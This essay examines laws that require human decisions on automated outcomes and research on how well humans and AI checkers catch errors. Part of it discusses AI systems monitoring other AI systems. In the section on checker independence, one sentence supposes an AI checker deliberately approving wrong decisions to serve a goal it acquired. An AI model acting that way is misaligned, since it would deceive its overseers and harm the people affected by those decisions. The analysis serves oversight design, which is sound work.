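The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human being to make certain decisions about workers, rather than only supervise the system that makes them. It covers companies that use automated monitoring or decision-making to organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed workers as well as employees. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of equivalent detriment, "shall be taken by a human being".

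If Article 10(5) had applied to Uber between 2018 and 2022, the company's software could not lawfully have suspended a driver, even for a few days. Uber could not have relied on the driver's contract or consent either, because Article 10(5) has no counterpart to the exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR. It also has no exception for urgent cases, so if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, a person must be on duty to decide whether to suspend the driver.

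A second AI system cannot take that decision, however independent it is of the first, but it can greatly affect which decisions reach the human. Article 10(5) covers only decisions against the worker, so a platform may let an AI checker dismiss weak fraud alerts before anyone sees them, or restore an account automatically when the evidence against the worker turns out to be unsound. Both outcomes benefit the worker and leave staff more time for the remaining alerts.

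The case is harder when a human approves whatever the software proposes. Article 10(5) does not include a test of meaningful involvement, so a platform might argue that it only needs a named employee to press the button. I don't expect that argument to succeed.

It would leave the worker with the fabricated human involvement that the Working Party rejected under Article 22. Article 10(2) also requires the people who oversee such systems to have the authority to override them.

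That paragraph also protects these people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. This addresses the AEPD's worry about reviewers whose employers discourage them from disagreeing. The platform must employ enough of these people. It must also evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives, at least every two years. Software may still allocate jobs and set prices under human supervision, and an AI checker could examine each of those decisions.

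Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of an automated decision, a contact person to discuss it with, and a review on request. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The article's heading is "Human review", but its second paragraph does not specify who conducts the review. In a dispute about the price of one delivery, a platform could argue that an AI system may conduct it as long as the reply is precise and substantiated. The heading weakens that argument. The argument is weaker still for a suspension, because upholding one is arguably a further decision against the worker, which only a human may take.

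Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and they may give workers more protection than it does. The maximum fines for breaching its articles on automated management are the same as those under the GDPR.

### Complaints to online platforms

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, a social network may remove a post automatically, but Article 20 gives the user a right to complain to the network. Under Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the network must decide these complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified employees and may not base its decisions "solely" on automated means.

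Lawyers can disagree about whether a person has to read each complaint. An article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) notes that this could take an enormous amount of labour, and argues that the wording leaves room for humans to supervise at a higher level. The word "supervision" supports that reading, since a supervisor in a call centre doesn't take every call. The second condition fits it less well. If an AI system reads a complaint, rejects it and sends the reply without any employee seeing it, the decision seems to rest solely on automated means.

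The lighter reading could be defended on the ground that Article 20(6) refers to "decisions" in the plural, so it may be enough for staff to sample them and correct the system. But this would give "solely" a looser meaning than it has in Article 22 of the GDPR, where a human must take part in the particular decision. The stricter reading therefore seems safer for a platform, though the text does not settle the matter.

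On the stricter reading, an AI checker may sort complaints, find the relevant rule and draft an answer, but a person must contribute to each outcome. On the more lenient reading, two AI systems could resolve routine complaints while staff audited the results. Under both readings, Article 20(6) also covers complaints that the user wins, so a network has less freedom to automate favourable decisions than a ride-hailing platform has under Article 10(5).

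### Refusals of medical treatment

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues make that decision. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

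Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. "Any other source" is broad enough to include both the AI system that proposed the denial and a second one that checked it, so the director must still exercise judgment even if the two agree.

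Both laws allow insurers to use AI to collect records or to find denials that look mistaken. It is less clear whether AI may approve a treatment alone. California's ban on decisions by AI lists only denial, delay and modification, which suggests that it may. But the rule that only professionals may determine medical necessity is not limited to those three actions, and a cautious insurer might apply it to approvals too. The inclusion of "delay" matters for the design of an AI checker. If the checker holds up an approval that it suspects is a mistake, the patient may wait for treatment because of a decision that no clinician made.

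California has since extended the idea from insurers to hospitals and clinics. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, the state's AB 1979 bars them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

### Dismissals in California

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even innocuous tools, as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The earlier bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new law bans a few uses of automated systems outright, such as inferring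 an employee's legally protected status, but requires human review only for disciplining or dismissing employees. Unlike Article 10(5) in the EU, SB 947 would not protect a self-employed driver whose account an app closes.

Under the statute, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must receive written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, with contact details for a person who can tell her more.

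A second AI system cannot do the corroborating, because its output would also come from an automated decision system. The definition includes any score, classification or recommendation that assists a human's decision and materially affects people. An employer might instead have a manager "corroborate" the first system's score by comparing it with the second's. The statute allows "other relevant corroborating or supporting information" and gives an open list of examples, such as personnel files, work product and witness interviews, which does not expressly exclude another machine's output. But the examples all point to evidence about the employee's work, and a manager who only compares two scores has not examined any of that evidence.

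A more ordinary weakness is that the human may use the same data as the system. Suppose a faulty clock records an employee as late on 12 mornings, and the software recommends dismissing her. A manager who counts the 12 entries has arguably corroborated the output. SB 947 allows the manager to interview witnesses but does not require the manager to talk to the employee, who might have explained that the clock was faulty. After the decision, the employee can request a description of her own data, but the law gives her no internal appeal.

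The threshold is also uncertain. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the phrase "primarily relies," which the statute does not define. Once someone shows that an automated system played a part, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the statute. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although public prosecutors can seek punitive damages. A collective agreement can waive the rules altogether if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management.

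### Where the laws leave room for an AI check

| Law | Decision | What a human must do | When | What an AI check may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Any output of a high-risk system | Supervise, with power to override or stop | While the system is in use | Examine individual outputs under human supervision |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Acting on a remote biometric match | Two people verify separately, subject to exceptions | Before any action | Filter matches first |
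| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract | Take the decision | Before it takes effect | Screen alerts, restore accounts |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10(2) and 11 | Other automated decisions, such as pay | Oversee and explain; the reviewer is not specified | During use and on request | Examine decisions; possibly conduct some reviews |
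| DSA, Article 20(6) | Complaints about content or accounts | Supervise; perhaps contribute to each decision | After a complaint | Sort and draft; possibly resolve routine complaints |
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care as not medically necessary | A licensed professional decides | Before the decision | Gather evidence; probably approve |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Denying care as not medically necessary | The medical director reviews individually | Before the denial | Advise the director |
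| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on an automated output | Corroborate the output | Before the employer uses it | Add evidence, but not replace the human |

The strictest laws cover decisions that take something away from an identifiable person, such as an account or a treatment. A human must make these decisions, so an AI checker can work only before that point. The biometric rule comes close to this, because nobody may act on a match the machine finds until two people agree. SB 947 also requires human involvement before a dismissal, but only when the employer relies primarily on the machine.

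The AI Act's general duty is much looser, and so is the DSA if read less strictly. Both could allow an AI system to check every case while people supervised the overall process. The Platform Work Directive restricts decisions in a person's favour even less, and SB 1120 probably does too. An AI checker that can only overturn wrong refusals therefore faces fewer legal obstacles than one that can also uphold refusals.

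None of these laws lets an organisation replace the required human by proving that a machine catches more errors, and none sets a maximum miss rate for the human. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive call for "effective" oversight, and most of the laws require the reviewer to have some form of competence or authority, but a reviewer with both can still miss the error in the tenant's refusal.

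## How well people catch the errors of automated decisions

Legislators who require a human reviewer usually assume that a competent person with enough authority will notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI output with known errors and counting how many they find. Across these tests, people found from about a fifth to about four-fifths of the errors, and the share depended heavily on the kind of error.

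### What reviewers find and miss

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people a task much like the caseworker's. The participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew where the errors were. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of figures that broke a rule about which values count, although the rules were on the screen.

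The tenant's refusal contains an error of that last kind. The system copied the brother's payment correctly but misapplied the rule on what counts as income. A caseworker won't find the error by comparing the figures with the bank statements, because they match.

Reviewers may also be confident when they are wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They resolved the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A council therefore learns little about the quality of its reviews by asking caseworkers how well they are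 doing.

Experts can do poorly too. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs. When errors are rare, that false alarm rate makes most objections mistaken. Suppose the caseworker performs equally well on 1,000 refusals, of which 10 are wrong. She catches four or five of the wrong ones and disputes 99 of the correct ones, so about 96% of her objections are mistaken, and her manager might reasonably start to ignore them.

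### Automation bias

Automation bias can make people follow bad advice against the evidence, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which gave the product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

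The strength of the bias in ordinary work is less clear. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When specialists did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent.

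The radiologists don't fit that pattern, since they were specialists doing a familiar task, but they were reading for an experiment. A trial in real consultations, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors with and without the chatbot's help. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the AI, but it doesn't show how many wrong assessments they would have caught.

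A benefits caseworker probably falls in between. She knows far more about income rules than an online worker knows about reoffending, but if her manager counts the files she closes, she has the same reason to hurry.

### Anchoring on the machine's answer

Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first answer one sees, and it can affect people who don't especially trust machines. A caseworker who opens the tenant's file without seeing a verdict has to decide whether each payment is income. If the screen already shows "income above limit", she is more likely to check whether anything looks wrong with that conclusion, and she may not notice that a bank transfer from a relative was counted as income.

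Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* describes experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. After seeing a risk score, they gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without realising it. They could have disagreed with the score and still focused more on risk because they had seen it.

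People seem to anchor on the machine's particular answer more than on its early record. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how participants handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind about AI.

### Rare errors

According to the summary of human-factors research in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), people watching for a signal are more likely to miss it as it becomes rarer and the watch grows longer. This complicates human oversight, because an AI system's errors become rarer as it improves. If one refusal in 200 is wrong and a caseworker reads 20 a day, she sees a wrong one about every two weeks.

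Most experiments make the reviewer's task much easier by including a larger share of errors. The automated answer was wrong for four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored their participants, and for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the radiology study. Catch rates from such experiments may therefore be too high as estimates for an office where nearly every file is correct.

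Attention can also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task after such a failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for that.

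### Volume and time pressure

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers. That allowed less than 15 seconds per answer, including time to read the model solution. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

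The caseworker who has to approve 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. That is enough time to confirm that a file exists and that the totals add up, but not to read the whole file, think about what the payments were, or investigate a loan.

The office may also reward officials for not trying to catch errors. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational for an individual official to rely on the machine. On this view, a council can't fix the problem just by telling its staff to concentrate.

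Even a little extra work seems to discourage people from objecting, whether or not the objection is correct. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy did not fall. A council that asks caseworkers for written reasons when they overturn a refusal, but not when they confirm one, should expect them to overturn fewer.

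### Authority to disagree

A reviewer who finds an error must also be free to act on it, so the AEPD checks whether reviewers are under pressure, as well as what formal powers they have.

Giving people the authority to override an algorithm doesn't ensure that they override it in the right cases. Green notes that judges in several American jurisdictions often override risk scores to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They are frequently harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

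Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found a similar problem with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI they had. They were willing to disagree, but they didn't disagree more often with the biased AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which describes the same research for the European Commission, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it.

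### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest synthesis of earlier evidence, though it covers the slightly different question of whether people and AI make better decisions together than either would alone. It analyses 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

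The losses came from tasks in which participants chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as a caseworker does when confirming or overturning a refusal. Tasks in which participants created something, such as text or an image, showed a small gain (*g* = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant on its own, but it differed significantly from the loss on decision tasks.

The more useful finding concerns who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding them made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design:

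| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews will overrule the AI when it is right.

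These experiments predate most current language models, so they are out of date as a guide to what AI can do. But combining people and AI may still be difficult. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

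So adding a caseworker could make the council's decisions less accurate if the system is better than she is at the whole task. She could still be worth having if she is better at one part of it, such as recognising which payments need an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between people and AI in advance. The average result was positive but far too uncertain to show whether dividing tasks this way helps.

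### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green draws a more radical conclusion from this kind of evidence. He argues that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies demand of them, and that these policies cause harm themselves by making it acceptable to adopt systems that nobody should be using.

One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in such programs but relied on judges to use their discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to consult a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and the worries about its quality remain if it is allowed to.

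A human reviewer also lets an organisation promote a system's strengths but play down its role when criticised. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about support for job seekers. When critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that a person reviews. If something goes wrong, managers and suppliers can blame the reviewer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare such talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing and ask for evidence of what the human changes.

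Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. In the first, a public agency that wants to use an algorithm must explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it must also show by experiment that they can do the job, preferably testing laypeople first and then the staff who will use the system. In the second, the public or an elected body must approve the plan before the system is used, and the agency must keep monitoring how its staff interact with it.

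Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For the rest, the right mix of human and algorithmic judgment depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should make decisions that need much discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, people can leave most of it to the algorithm, and too much human involvement might make the results worse.

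I think he is right to demand evidence, but his pessimism may not fully apply to the tenant's case. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and no reviewer can look up the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* also notes that most of the studies that found automation bias used predictive tasks. In the tenant's case, the question is whether a past payment was a loan, and a reviewer might settle that with one telephone call. However, the participants who corrected only 31% of the rule-based errors also had everything they needed in front of them.

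### What improves human review

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer judge before seeing the AI's answer. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it helped. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before they received advice from an AI. Members of the American public switched to incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. These rates are far below the radiologists' losses, but the tasks and measures differ, so judging first may explain only part of the gap. It also takes more work, because the caseworker has to do the whole assessment herself.

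The experiment with the coding agent offers some indirect evidence on *seeded errors*, the planted mistakes that the EDPS proposes. Participants were vigilant immediately after a visible failure, but over the whole session they caught 39% of hidden defects before such a failure and 40% after it. An occasional planted error may therefore do very little to help people catch real ones.

Telling reviewers what they missed might help more. The same participants saw their results after three tasks, and their success rate with hidden defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They also had more practice by then, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the feedback.

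*Protected time* is probably necessary for a proper review, but the evidence for its effect is weak. In one study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference may be the time it took to repair the code. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time and accuracy. After they adjusted for other factors, slower participants were more accurate but also raised more false alarms. Neither study gave some reviewers extra time at random, which would be necessary to measure how much it helps.

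How many errors are caught also depends on the reviewer. People with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors in the greenhouse gas experiment. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers resolved 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. This suggests that the council should look for someone who knows benefits law well and is sceptical of the new system.

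Some popular remedies have limited effects. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, although it was only 75 pence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. According to Green, training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it.

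AI can also help people review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in the paperwork behind default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued does not respond. Reviewers who used it were 6% more accurate, spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address. Their work was close to what the tenant's caseworker does, although they were checking documents for a court rather than an AI's decision.

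### What weak human review implies for an AI checker

If people often miss errors in automated decisions, an organisation can't defend using a human reviewer simply by saying that a person will catch them. But this doesn't show that another AI system would do better.

AI checkers also miss many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper. This is worrying for the tenant, whose file lacks the one fact that would explain the payment.

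Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a checker that flagged every sentence would have caught all 100 errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both missed mistakes and false alarms for an AI checker of research papers. The checker found 60% of the planted mistakes, and in a separate set of papers, human reviewers confirmed 83% of the mistakes it reported.

The machine's 60% can't be fairly compared with the 44% that the experts caught in *EduPanel*, because the machine was looking for mistakes in research papers and the experts were looking for errors in an AI's assessments of teaching videos. To compare the caseworker with system (b), the council would have to test both on the same refusals, with errors about as rare as they are in practice. It would also have to look at which errors (b) missed, since a second system that counts loans as earnings would confirm the tenant's refusal every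 time.

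## When an AI checker is independent of the system it checks

The council's cheapest check is to run the same system on the tenant's file again. This can catch mistakes that vary between runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may misread a digit on a payslip once and read it correctly the next time. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong.

A second run of the same system will repeat mistakes that come from how it interprets files. Suppose the system makes 500 wrong decisions in 10,000. Of these, 100 are random slips, each with a 1% chance of happening on a given run, and the other 400 come from misapplying a rule, as when it counted the brother's loan as earnings. A second run would repeat about one of the slips and all 400 rule-based errors, so it would expose only about a fifth of the wrong decisions.

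### Asking a model to examine its own answer

The council could instead show the system its first answer and ask it to look for mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested how well this works with 14 open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Tsui wrote two versions of each problem with the same error, placing it in the user's message in one and in the model's own answer, which the model then continued, in the other.

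Models often corrected an error in the user's message but left the same error in their own answer. Tsui measures this blind spot as one minus the ratio of the success rate after the model's own error to the success rate after the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but 28% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%. Some of the problems were trivial sums, so ignorance can't fully explain the blind spot. Tsui traces it to training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting their own mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

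The council can't rely on a model to catch errors in the refusal just because the refusal is presented as someone else's work. Planted errors differ from the errors a model actually makes. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made unprompted and showed them to the same models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. They may have missed some of the others because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which rewording the prompt would not provide.

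None of the 14 was a reasoning model, the newer type that works through a problem at length before answering and often corrects itself along the way. This self-correction seems to leave less for a separate self-check to find. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models from seven families of related models, both at solving problems and at checking solutions. Models from the reasoning families Qwen3 and DeepSeek already checked their own work in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Asking these reasoning models to check again added almost nothing.

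Across the study, self-checks helped least and checks by a model from another family helped most. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to pass wrong answers that they or closely related models had produced, but slightly less likely to pass wrong answers from other families.

Models can also favour their own output when they grade it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when the judge had to apply a list of specific criteria. The bias was stronger when the judge recognised the output as its own, and familiar wording did not fully explain it. Its size is hard to establish, though. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies did not separate bias from real differences in quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. According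 to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), later researchers separated the two with human labels or tasks that have verifiable answers.

### When an outside test can settle the matter

A self-check is much more useful when the system can run a test whose result doesn't depend on its own judgment. A calculator can confirm a sum, test cases can show whether a program returns the right values, and proof-checking software can verify each step of a formal proof. It doesn't matter much if the same model runs these tests.

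Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. Solving a Sudoku can take a long time, but to check a completed grid you only have to go through its rows, columns and boxes. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematical and logical problems like this. It helped less with factual questions, where the checker needs essentially the same knowledge as the solver.

The tenant's file contains both kinds of problem. Ordinary software can add up the payments and compare the total with the legal limit, and the council should use it. But the total is correct if the brother's payment counts, and no calculation can determine whether it should. An outside test covers only what someone designed it to cover. Automatic checks missed defects in the programming tasks of Dissanayake and colleagues, and a formal proof can be valid even when its premises misdescribe the real problem.

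### What independence consists of

When no outside test exists, the council needs a checker that is unlikely to make the same mistake as the decider. System (b) comes from another supplier, but that does not guarantee its independence. A checker from another supplier can still depend on the decider through any of its model and training data, its information about the case, its instructions, its owner's incentives, and its power to stop a decision.

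A checker with a different name may still run on the same model, because many suppliers build their products on a model they license from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Separately developed models may also have learned from much of the same text. Even using a different type of AI may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, which is a different kind of AI judge.

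*Information* matters just as much in the tenant's case. Her file doesn't mention the loan, so a second system that reads only the file will miss it too. A mediocre model that can ask her about the payment might be a better check than an excellent one that can't.

The two systems may also share their *instructions*. The council will probably give both suppliers the same guidance on income, and if that guidance omits family loans, both systems may count them as income. (b) is also less independent if the council asks it whether the refusal is justified, because it then starts from the decider's answer. If the council instead asks (b) to work out the tenant's income from the bank statements and compares the results afterwards, (b) at least has to classify the payment itself.

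*Ownership and incentives* concern the people behind the software. A company that supplies both the decider and the checker has a reason not to publicize the decider's faults. A separate company may have a similar reason if it depends on the council for its next contract and the council dislikes delays. It could set (b) to flag a refusal only when evidence of a mistake is overwhelming. An AI checker could also deliberately approve wrong decisions because doing so serves some goal it has acquired, and its record on ordinary mistakes might not reveal this.

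Finally, the checker needs *power to stop the decision*. If (b) sends its warnings to an inbox that nobody reads, it protects the tenant no better than Ofqual's advisory group protected the students. The decider's owner also shouldn't be able to turn (b) off or make it less sensitive for raising too many objections. Buying (b) from another supplier doesn't provide these safeguards, so the council has to arrange them itself.

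A checker can be independent in some of these ways but not others. Two models could make fairly different mistakes despite coming from one company, or nearly the same mistakes despite coming from rivals. The council can read contracts to establish who owns (b) and what (b) may stop, but it needs data on the systems' errors to find out whether they overlap.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the decider and the checker each decide the same 10,000 yes/no cases, and each gets 5% of them wrong. Each system scores 1 for every case it gets wrong and 0 for every case it gets right. The correlation between the two sets of scores is called φ (phi). It is 0 if knowing which cases one system got wrong doesn't help predict which ones the other got wrong, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same cases.

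If *p* is the error rate of each system, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term, *p*², is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlation, and it is largest when φ = 1, where the whole expression becomes *p*. Here *p*² is 0.0025 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.0475, which gives these results for the 10,000 cases:

| φ | Both wrong | Decider's errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly flagged | Checker's miss rate |
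|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 475 | 475 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 144 | 356 | 356 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 263 | 237 | 237 | 53% |
| 0.75 | 381 | 119 | 119 | 76% |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The checker is 95% accurate in every row, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that figure whether the checker caught nearly all of the decider's errors or none of them.

Because the decisions are yes/no, two systems that are both wrong about a case give the same answer. When φ is 0, the systems agree on 9,050 cases, and about 0.3% of those shared answers are wrong. When φ is 0.5, they agree on 9,526 cases, and about 2.8% are wrong. The council might find the higher agreement reassuring, even though each shared answer is about ten times as likely to be wrong.

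The table also shows that when two equally accurate systems disagree on a yes/no question, each is right half the time, even if they are perfectly independent. The council can use disagreements to find cases that need more attention, but something else, such as new evidence or a person, has to settle them.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers worried about shared errors long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. Swedish railways used two such programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

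In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

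Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests, eight failed. Based on the statistics that Knight and Leveson report, independent failures would have produced only about 126 tests on which more than one program failed.

Drawing the students from separate universities did not prevent this. Some students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. Others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to a fault in the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, leading different people to make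 mistakes in the same places.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and its designers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they had concluded only that the method's reliability may be lower than a calculation based on independence predicts, and had acknowledged that one experiment with one problem could not show that the method never works.

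*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 initial tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. They drew the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be a different circle.

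In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues also traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification. The council would have the same problem if it gave both of its suppliers the same unclear guidance.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one exceptionally bad program, which failed 10,469 times but can be outvoted by two better programs. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because a majority of their programs made the same mistake. A second or third system can therefore be very useful against faults peculiar to one system while doing nothing about faults the systems share.

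### Language models that share mistakes

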